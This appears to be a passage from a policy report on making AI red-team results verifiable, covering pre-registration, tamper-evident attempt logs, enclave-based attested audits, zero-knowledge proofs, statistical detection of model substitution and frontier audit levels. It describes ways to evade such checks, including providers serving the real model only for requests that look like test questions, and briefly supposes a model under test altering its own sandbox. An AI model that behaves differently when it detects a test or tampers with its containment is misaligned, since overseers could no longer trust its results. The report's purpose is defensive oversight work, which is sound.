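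A firm can improve its chance of passing by stopping early, even if it keeps every result and scores each one correctly. Suppose a model's real rate is 4% and the buyer requires a rate below 3%. A firm that commits to 1,000 attempts has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If it checks the rate after every 100 attempts and stops as soon as the rate is below 3%, it has a 23% chance of passing at the first check and about a 30% chance of passing by the second.

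A developer can also hire three firms and publish only the mildest report. If each firm has a 50% chance of missing a particular weakness, there is an 88% chance that at least one misses it. Or the developer can hire a single firm that it knows to be gentle, which leaves no hidden test to find.

### Has this happened in AI evaluation?

The best evidence comes from a popularity ranking rather than safety tests. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

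To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that can pick the higher score can gain places through luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the experiment with identical copies.

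Testers can also choose among ways of running a test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect.

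Nobody seems to have measured how often developers leave out red-team results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting as a threat and gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes the positive one, but this is only an illustration. To measure the problem, researchers would need a list of the tests that took place, and medicine has something close to such a list for its own studies.

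### What clinical-trial registries achieved

ClinicalTrials.gov, a US public register, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, required the sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the law. Before the law, journals published all 72 positive trials without misleading interpretations. Of the 29 other trials, ten went unpublished and seven were published with misleading interpretations. A doctor who read only the journals would have found 91 trials. If the doctor took the seven misleading papers as successes, 87% of those trials would have looked positive, compared with the real share of 71% across all 101 trials. After the law, sponsors registered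 and reported all 41 trials. Only six were not positive, and one of those was published with a misleading interpretation. That is an improvement, but six trials are too few to show how much of it came from the law.

*Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* examined a larger sample, of heart and diabetes drugs, and found that the share of trials with posted results rose from 28% to 90%. But both studies covered trials that supported drug approvals, and companies had shown those trials to the regulator anyway.

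Reporting is worse where nobody is waiting for the results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found that 19% had not reported any results five years after completion, even in a conference abstract. In 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be legally required to report results had none on the register. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency didn't disclose which period it had examined.

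Sponsors have faced little enforcement. According to McDermott, another law firm, the FDA has sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, escalated eight of them, and imposed no fines. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* also cites earlier work showing that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid having to disclose the results.

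Even so, the clinical trial register lets outsiders count the trials with missing results. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 specific trials. There seems to be no comparable register of red-team tests.

### Registering the protocol before the test

The table shows which kinds of omission each remedy can expose.

| Remedy | Dropped campaigns | Dropped attempts | Early stopping | Choice of tester |
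|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the protocol first | If the developer registers every campaign | If it fixes the number and the exclusions | Yes | If it names every tester hired |
| Numbering attempts | No | Once the firm has registered them | No | No |
| Outside recorder | For access through the recorder | Yes | With a registered plan | For testers who use it |
| Access and billing records | Often | Often | With a registered plan | Often, from payments |
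| Advance agreement to publish | For tests it covers | No | No | For tests it covers |

To pre-register a test, the firm puts its protocol in the log before the first attempt. The entry should give the model version, the tester, the number of attempts, the rules for scoring and excluding attempts and for stopping the test, and the date the result is due. If that date passes with no result, anyone can see that one is missing. The firm can still stop after 100 attempts, but readers will know that it had planned 2,000.

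Several recent proposals would bring some of this to AI. Vaccaro's template, written for behavioral experiments on AI agents rather than red-teaming, asks for exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, retry limits, exclusion rules, and the number of prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

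None of these is compulsory. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for a mandate, notes that AI publication venues don't require pre-registration. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the number of attempts and retries, subject to security or confidentiality concerns. It doesn't ask evaluators to pre-register tests or count the runs they left out.

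The obvious way to cheat is to run the test before registering it. Researchers using Vaccaro's pre-registration template must declare that data collection hasn't begun. She concedes that they can lie, although the declaration makes lying riskier. She thinks the low cost of AI tests makes pre-registration more necessary, because researchers can easily keep trying until something works, though some other researchers consider it pointless for the same reason.

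A better defense is to leave part of the test undecided. In the ten-campaign example, the developer could find 100 prompts that the model handles safely, register them and pass. If the tester instead draws 100 new prompts at random after registration, the chance of a clean result goes back to about 13%.

### Does every attempt have an outcome?

Numbering the attempts in a campaign makes some omissions visible. If the record skips from attempt 699 to 701, a verifier can ask about attempt 700. But a firm that deletes attempt 700 before registering anything can renumber the rest so that no gap appears.

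Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a stricter scheme. It is an individual's draft for recording when AI systems refuse requests, with no standing as a standard and no known implementation outside the author's organization. When a request arrives, the system must create an ATTEMPT entry before it begins any safety check. It later adds one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced something, or ERROR if it broke down. Kamimura's completeness invariant is the rule that every registered ATTEMPT has exactly one outcome, so that

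ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR.

For the firm's test, the counts might be 2,000 = 1,870 + 120 + 10. The 40 successes would be among the 120 generated replies, which can also include harmless answers to harmful requests. An ATTEMPT without an outcome points to an unfinished request or incomplete logging, much like a trial left "ongoing." An outcome without an ATTEMPT suggests that somebody invented the outcome or failed to log the request. The log operator doesn't enforce the rule, so a verifier has to count the entries.

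The sum can balance even if the record is badly incomplete. If the firm removed all 40 successful attempts together with their outcomes, the sum would be 1,960 = 1,870 + 80 + 10. Kamimura acknowledges this and says that detecting such a removal requires a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as the log itself. Once the firm has registered the entries, it can't remove an attempt and its outcome undetected. It should therefore register each ATTEMPT before the reply arrives, when it doesn't yet know which ones it will want to remove.

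A developer could still leave some attempts out of the log entirely. Kamimura writes that the scheme does not offer "cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred." In the October 2026 version, Kamimura also withdrew an earlier claim that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging, and now claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts. A developer could try its prompts in an unlogged session, see which ones the model refuses, and then repeat only those with the log running.

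### Records that someone else keeps

An outside body could run a recorder, a server that sits between the testers and the model and numbers, timestamps and signs every prompt and reply. If the testers can reach the model only through the recorder, they can't run unlogged tests. The developer still can, because it has the model's files and can run another copy on its own machines.

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project with similar aims. The company intends to fit two servers with equipment that compares a signed list of computing jobs with measurements from the machines. Lucid concedes that it can't verify what happens on undeclared machines. Kamimura likewise warns that trusted hardware doesn't by itself show that every request was logged.

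Verifiers can also use records that people keep for other reasons. If the testing firm registered 2,000 attempts but the developer billed it for 3,100 requests, the firm has to explain the other 1,100, though retries and setup might account for some of them. The developer's payments could show that it hired three testing firms when its report mentions only one. Checking these records seems like the most practical option for an auditor who already has access to the accounts, but free access and in-house testing leave no invoices, and the developer keeps many of the records itself.

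No record will show that a developer picked a lenient testing firm from the start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies finance an assessment fund. This would help if the fund also assigned the testers.

### Agreeing in advance to publish

A developer is more likely to agree to publish a result before it knows that the result is bad. In Lucid's project, a government-funded institute will attack verification equipment under a plan that Lucid doesn't see beforehand. Before testing begins, both sides will agree to publish the findings, including negative ones. This is the company's own account of future work, and the target isn't a chat model, but a red-teaming contract could use the same terms.

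Such a contract should set a publication deadline and let the tester publish alone if the developer misses it. Experience with clinical trials suggests that a duty to report, by itself, will leave many results missing. Singh and colleagues would give developers no choice about publication. They want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. Chatbot Arena can do this because it runs the tests and holds the scores. An outside tester could do the same, but only for the tests it ran.

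### The developers' reply

Developers can object that nobody can fully specify exploratory testing in advance. OpenAI reports that in a test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's red team found an attack pattern that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, then built custom software to apply it across long conversations. The testers couldn't have registered that pattern in advance, and restricting them to a fixed list of prompts might have stopped them from finding it.

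Like a standard, though, a registered protocol can specify the process and let the testers choose the attacks. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers state beforehand how early results will change the later stages, and asks them to label everything else exploratory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document each refinement they make to a protocol during an evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Its guidance excludes red-teaming, but a red team could easily keep the same records.

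A registered plan matters when a developer cites a low attack success rate as evidence of safety, because the testers may have left out some of their attempts. Readers don't need a registered plan to believe in an attack that works.

The other objection is that publishing every failure may help attackers. Official institutes partly agree. According to UK AISI's summary of a post by its Canadian counterpart, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold hazardous datasets and details of attacks that work. A sealed commitment, made with salted hashes, addresses most of this concern. If the developer publishes only the totals alongside it, attackers learn that 40 attempts succeeded, but not how.

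Sealing everything would let developers hide bad results again. A developer could seal ten protocols, run ten campaigns and open only the one that went well. If the hashes carry no names, nobody can tell that the other nine concern the same model. The public part of each entry therefore has to include the model version, the tester and the date the result is due. Competitors may learn something about the developer's release plans from these details, but that seems reasonable if the developer wants outsiders to rely on the result.

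The developer can still run tests in-house and never register them. A verifier can ask it to sign a statement listing every campaign it ran or commissioned on that version. The statement doesn't prove the list is complete, but if an employee or an invoice later reveals a campaign missing from the list, the developer will have made a false statement rather than just failed to disclose it.

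## How can a result be tied to the model that was tested and the model in use?

Suppose the developer's list of campaigns is complete and the March test has passed every check so far. In June the hospital starts using the chat model and receives its answers from the developer's servers. The hospital cannot tell from the March record which model is writing those answers.

The developer may run a different model from the one tested for a harmless reason, such as an update that fixed a fault, or to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise one model and secretly answer with another. Some send only a random share of requests to the substitute, and others evade benchmarks, for example by using the advertised model only for requests that look like test questions.

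The hospital therefore needs evidence tying the 2% result to the model the firm attacked, and tying that model to the one in use in June.

### What has to match

A hash of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can't by itself show whether a test result still applies to the model in use. The hash stays the same if the developer switches off a filter, rewrites the system prompt or connects the model to patient records. Rounding the weights to save memory changes it completely, although most replies may stay much the same.

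So the verifier also needs the configuration from the test record (system prompt, filters, temperature, tools), the template that wraps each message, the documents the model can read and the software that runs it. The developer can hash most of these. Some of the documents change daily, such as a hospital's records, so the developer can at best commit to which sources the model may read.

A hash that the developer publishes is still only a claim, because the hospital can't open the files on the developer's servers. Three methods could give the hospital better evidence.

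| Method | What the verifier gets | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A signed report of the software that produced a result or reply | The maker of the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that a model with a certain hash produced an output | Mathematics, and a great deal of computing |
| Statistical test | Evidence that replies do or don't look like the claimed model's | Usually, access to the claimed model's weights |

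### A sealed computer that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the owner can't read or alter, provided the hardware is sound. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician with full access to the server would find only encrypted data there.

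Encryption keeps the enclave's contents secret, and remote attestation lets the hospital check what they are. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, in a report that anyone can check.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The measurement must match software the verifier already trusts. The report must also contain a random number the verifier has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report from an uncompromised machine.

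The enclave can also include its own fresh public key in the report. The verifier encrypts its data with that key, and only the enclave described in the report can decrypt it.

Outsiders can connect a measurement to a program only if they have the source code and a way of building it that gives exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. According to Trask and colleagues, one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. They also point out that the program itself has to be safe. If it lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report.

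The report describes the software at one moment. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, most systems check trust only at start-up, so a program still has a clean report if an attacker takes control of it an hour later. MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, invited comments until the end of August 2026 on a draft framework for continuous checks. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test changed its own sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That would need continuous checks, since a hash taken at start-up stays the same even if the software changes later.

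### From the test to the customer in four steps

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to make both of the links the hospital needs. For the chat model, their protocol would work like this:

1. **Preparing the model.** This step is optional, for models too large for the enclave used in the test. An enclave starts and issues a signed report with its public key. The developer checks the report, encrypts the weights and sends them in. The enclave then quantizes the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It hashes the full model and the smaller one, signs a statement that the second came from the first, and returns the smaller model to the developer in encrypted form.

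2. **Running the audit.** A fresh enclave starts. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the testing firm sends in its encrypted test program and prompts, which it has agreed with a regulator beforehand. Neither company can read what the other has sent. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the part that signs the result.

3. **Publishing the result.** The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the prompts to a single result, such as the 2% rate. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

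4. **Serving customers.** Another enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own report. The developer loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Otherwise the hospital can send an encrypted question. It gets back a reply and a signed statement linking the model's hash, the question, the reply and the test result.

The last step also gives customers evidence to use against the developer or the tester. If the model gives the hospital dangerous advice in June, the hospital can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

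The pseudocode needs one fix before anyone builds this. Schnabl and colleagues write that the statement in step 3 covers the result, but the line that creates the statement lists only the hashes of the model and the test. If the signature left out the result, someone could attach a different result.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, and stored each weight in about four bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may draw toxic replies). They then ran the same benchmarks without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs such models.

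| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU. According to their table, that figure compares an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61) to the GPU ($0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

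The enclave itself didn't cause most of this difference. Nitro Enclaves had to run the model on CPUs, which are slow at this work. On the same number of cores, the enclave cut the speed by only about 10%, though it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. The enclave didn't cause the gap in accuracy either. The GPU setup ran the model at 16 bits per weight with different context settings, and the two setups that ran the 4-bit model without an enclave also scored well below the GPU setup.

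Even the prototype would be affordable for a single test. If the firm's 2,000 replies averaged 250 tokens, generating them in the enclave would cost about $29 and take a little over three days, compared with 60 cents and about 41 minutes on the GPU. The cost is a much bigger problem in step 4, because the developer would have to serve every customer this way.

### Where the chain can break

The whole scheme depends on trusting the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype this is Amazon, which also rents out the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on hardware from several makers, so that verifiers can choose which signature to trust. But the developer would then have to load its weights onto every maker's hardware, and a breach of any one enclave could leak them.

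Researchers have broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use side channels (indirect clues, such as patterns in encrypted data), malicious interrupts, and memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same place in memory. Once a flaw is known, verifiers can refuse reports from affected versions. That protects future tests, but a verifier would still have to decide whether to trust a result signed before the flaw was published.

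Step 1 raises a different problem, because the signature shows that the smaller model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues say the signature lets the developer deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the smaller one is "a valid approximation". When they compared three levels of rounding, they found 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. That is reassuring, but 12 in 500 is compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.2%, and two models with the same rate can fail on different prompts. A developer could in principle also train a model whose faults appear only at one level of precision. It is safer to test the version that customers will get.

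Matching the weights also doesn't verify everything around them. If the developer adds a system prompt outside the enclave, it will appear in the signed statement as part of the hospital's question, and a filter added outside won't appear at all. The measured software therefore has to include both. Bicakci's design for grant reviews similarly uses a signed bundle that lets an auditor check the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the exact input. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already offers a service that runs a language model in an enclave, with a public policy listing the versions of the model, the software and the system prompt it has approved.

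The prototype ran benchmarks with prompts fixed in advance. Schnabl and colleagues note that 1.78% of ToxicChat's prompts are jailbreak attempts, which makes it a very mild form of attack. Nothing in the protocol prevents the test program from including an AI attacker that adapts to each refusal, but they did not try this.

The enclave also releases only one overall result, so a verifier can't re-score the replies. A red-teaming firm would do better to have the enclave sign a hash of all the transcripts as well, and keep the encrypted transcripts for later checks.

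Finally, whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. A developer that did so whenever a test was going badly would leave no signed result, so the test plan still has to go into the log beforehand.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents the first full demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluating many kinds of model.

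The developer converts its model into a long list of arithmetic steps, called a circuit. A setup procedure then produces two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small public one for checking them. For each test prompt, the developer runs the model and makes a proof that a model with this circuit and weight hash produces the recorded output from that prompt. The verifier checks the proof with the public key and never sees the weights, though it can tell the general type of model from the circuit.

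In the simplest version, the developer publishes all the proofs with the inputs and outputs, and anyone can calculate the score. If the developer wants to hide the outputs, it can instead publish one more proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the results add up to the stated accuracy. This works well for multiple-choice answers. For red-teaming, the developer would also have to prove that each free-text reply was scored correctly, so if a second language model did the scoring, the developer would need proofs for that model too.

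A proof about the March test shows only that a model with that hash exists and gives those outputs. To link the test to the model in use, South and colleagues' scheme lets customers challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from a model with the same hash. Suppose the developer secretly answers 10% of the hospital's questions with a cheaper model. If the hospital challenges 29 randomly chosen replies, there is a 95% chance that at least one came from the cheaper model, and the developer will almost certainly be unable to prove that such a reply came from the tested one. The developer has to record the random choices made in generating each reply, because without them even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce it.

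South and colleagues also suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the customer gets the answer at once and the proof later. The delay could be very long. Their largest language model was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, about 32,000 times smaller than the Llama model in the enclave prototype. Proving one step of it took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took only 2.69 seconds.

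A language model writes one token per step, and each step needs its own proof. At that speed, 2,000 replies of 250 tokens would take about 44 years of computing. A thousand machines working in parallel would still need about 16 days, and that is for a model far too small to be useful as a chatbot. More specialized software should be faster than this general-purpose tool, but Schnabl and colleagues described the method in 2025 as orders of magnitude slower, and in April 2026 Bicakci still considered it computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. These are assessments, not new measurements, but they suggest that a verifier shouldn't expect such proofs for a leading model soon.

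### Testing the interface from outside

If the developer offers neither enclaves nor proofs, a verifier can still run statistical tests on the model's replies. These tests are harder to evade than a direct question about which model is replying, because a provider can easily instruct a substitute to give the right name.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a recent one. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the provider, then runs each reply through its own copy of the claimed model to see how likely that model was to write it. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. For each reply, the auditor calculates

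*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

where *s* is the surprisal of each token, *H* is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and σ² is its variance. A reply from the claimed model should usually have a *z* near zero. A large *z* means that the reply contains words the claimed model would be unlikely to choose.

An honest provider can also produce odd scores if it uses a different temperature or discourages repetition. These settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model that answers a few requests affects only the scores of those replies. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. It compares this count with a threshold it set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

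The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services offering one of two open models. The researchers then mixed in real replies from other models to imitate a provider that substitutes another model 10% of the time. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and type of request, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It did better with replies of up to 400 tokens than with replies of up to 30, and with 400 requests than with 200.

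With ordinary user settings, it never detected the substitution when 10% of replies came from an older version of the Qwen model served on the developer's own platform. When 25% did, it detected the substitution 7% of the time. When another provider served the same older version, it detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time, so the outcome can depend on who is running the substitute.

Earlier tests compare the provider's replies with reference replies instead. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply among others generated by a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, this test and another never detected 10% substitution after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. This result deserves some caution because the researchers adapted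 the rival methods themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that text-only tests resist some evasions but not others, and that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give stronger evidence where the provider reveals them.

These tests cost very little. *API-TAIL* puts one audit at less than 16 cents in fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU. A positive result is a good reason to repeat the test and ask for an explanation, but it isn't proof of cheating. If one provider in 20 substituted models, and the test caught all of them but also flagged honest providers at the highest false-alarm rate observed, more than half of the flagged providers would be honest.

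The hospital faces a larger difficulty because the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, which it can download for an open model but not for most commercial ones. A developer could let the auditor do the scoring inside an enclave, but a developer willing to do that could probably serve the model from one as well. The testing firm could instead save the model's replies to a few hundred harmless prompts in March, and the hospital could compare them with replies to the same prompts in June. This might reveal that the model had been completely replaced, but would probably miss a partial replacement.

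The other difficulty is that *API-TAIL* deliberately does not flag a changed temperature or default system prompt. That suits a customer checking that it is getting the model it paid for. But for safety, a new system prompt may matter more than a new model, and a provider could pass this test after removing every safety instruction the firm had attacked in March.

### Have laboratories tried enclaves?

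*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial with a leading laboratory, which was mostly a rehearsal. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI to run a test on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transfers and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

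In the second trial, the model's weights and the test prompts were actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* on 27 August 2026 that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing them its weights or seeing their prompts. Isaac and colleagues compare this to making sure a student hasn't seen the exam beforehand. The model ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, taken from a reserve set belonging to the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore AISI ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

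According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this pilot in their 2026 report, which comes from the participating organizations. Each side was meant to be able to hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts could call only approved functions that can't send data out. Google's software for running Gemini contained too many proprietary functions for this to be practical, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services signed and checked the remote attestation report.

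This last point seems the most serious, because Trask and colleagues base the security of enclaves on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model under test, and AVERI had to rely partly on Google's word that the machine was hiding AVERI's prompts from Google.

The pilot showed that a major developer would put a commercial model into such a system. But the pilot's purpose was to keep the test questions secret, which is only part of what the hospital needs. The report gives no scores and describes no way for a Gemini user to check that the public service runs the same weights.

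It is also unclear how much slower a GPU enclave is. Both pilot reports cite a slowdown of less than 5% from other sources. The 2026 report's source is a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished GPU version of their own system to have an overhead of perhaps five times, but they hadn't measured it either. Model size may be a greater obstacle than speed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, but the largest models need many working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

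NIST has also begun working with OpenMined to use PySyft for evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### Recording a human red-team session

The pilots all used prompts written beforehand. Testers who change tactics after each refusal could also work through an enclave, because the customer-serving step in *Attestable Audits* already signs every prompt and reply. The testing firm would check the enclave's report, connect to the enclave and start attacking the model. It would finish with 2,000 signed exchanges, each tied to the hash of the March model.

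The protocol would need changes for red-teaming. As written, the enclave shuts down after a single reply. Copying the model into a new enclave takes up to two minutes, so 2,000 attempts could require nearly 67 hours of loading. One enclave should instead keep running for the whole session. Each signature should also cover the earlier turns of the conversation, since otherwise somebody could present a harmful reply without the messages that led to it.

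Signatures alone wouldn't stop the firm from throwing away exchanges it didn't like. The enclave should therefore number each exchange, as an outside recorder would, and sign the total when the session ends. If there is no signed total, someone may have switched the machine off early.

Speed matters more when people test a model than when a benchmark runs. At the prototype's 1.84 tokens per second, a tester would wait more than two minutes for a 250-token reply, so human red-teaming would realistically need a GPU enclave.

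Keeping the prompts secret from the developer can also remove a safeguard from the test. Developers often monitor how customers use their models and may block an account that keeps asking for dangerous material. If that monitoring runs outside the enclave, it can't read the firm's prompts, so the firm will be attacking a system with one safeguard fewer than the public version. The developer can move the monitoring inside the enclave or leave it out of the test, but the signed record should show which it did.

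An enclave also can't identify who is typing. Each tester could sign prompts with a personal key, but a beginner who borrowed an expert's key would produce equally valid signatures. The verifier still has to use the usual methods to find out who the testers were.

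## What do schemes for attesting to AI tests require of the verifier?

The hospital will probably read a statement from a verifier that has re-scored a transcript or checked an enclave's report, rather than do either itself. It needs to know what the verifier saw, who paid the verifier and whether the statement is still valid. Three proposals from 2026 set rules for such statements.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of entire AI companies. OVERT (*Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust*, 2026) is a standard that covers signed records an AI system produces while in use. Hillier's *AI Governance Verified* (2026) proposes a way to certify how an organization manages the AI it uses. None of the three is mainly about adversarial testing, so the hospital could use each to answer only some of its questions.

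| | Frontier AI auditing | OVERT | AI Governance Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | Anything from replies and company statements to all internal records | Hashes and signed records, without the prompts or replies | Policies, logs and other evidence in eight areas |
| Whom it must be independent of | The developer, with stricter rules at higher levels | The organization running the system, at the top level | The organization and its model suppliers |
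| What it issues | A report with conclusions at a stated level | Confirmation that the signed records support a claim | A certificate giving a maturity level for each area |
| How long that holds | Until an assumption behind it fails | Each record covers one decision | For a past period of at least 3, 6 or 12 months, unless revoked |

Two of these schemes call their levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, but the scales are unrelated. AAL stands for "AI Assurance Level" in the auditing proposal and for "Attestation Assurance Level" in OVERT. A company that advertises "AAL-3" could mean that auditors have spent years inside it with access to everything, or that its software signs its own logs. This report therefore uses "frontier AAL-3" and "OVERT AAL-3" to distinguish them.

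### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information."

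They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can be misleading about the rest. A developer might have a well-defended public model and an internal one with fewer restrictions. Or it might protect its public interface but leave the model's files easy to steal, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. In both cases, the 2% attack success rate could be accurate and still not reflect the company's most serious risk.

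The proposal has four levels. The costs are loose estimates, and the forecasts date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it still takes on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | Already |
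| Frontier AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; safety documents, computing records and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| Frontier AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
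| Frontier AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend frontier AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and frontier AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At frontier AAL-1, the auditor does some red-teaming itself but mostly takes the developer's word for everything else. At frontier AAL-2, it re-runs a sample of the developer's tests, can detect cherry-picked results, and uses statistical signatures to check whether the model it audited is the one in use. The hospital would therefore need at least frontier AAL-2 to get much help with hidden campaigns or substituted models. Even then, the auditor could miss a long-running effort to conceal something.

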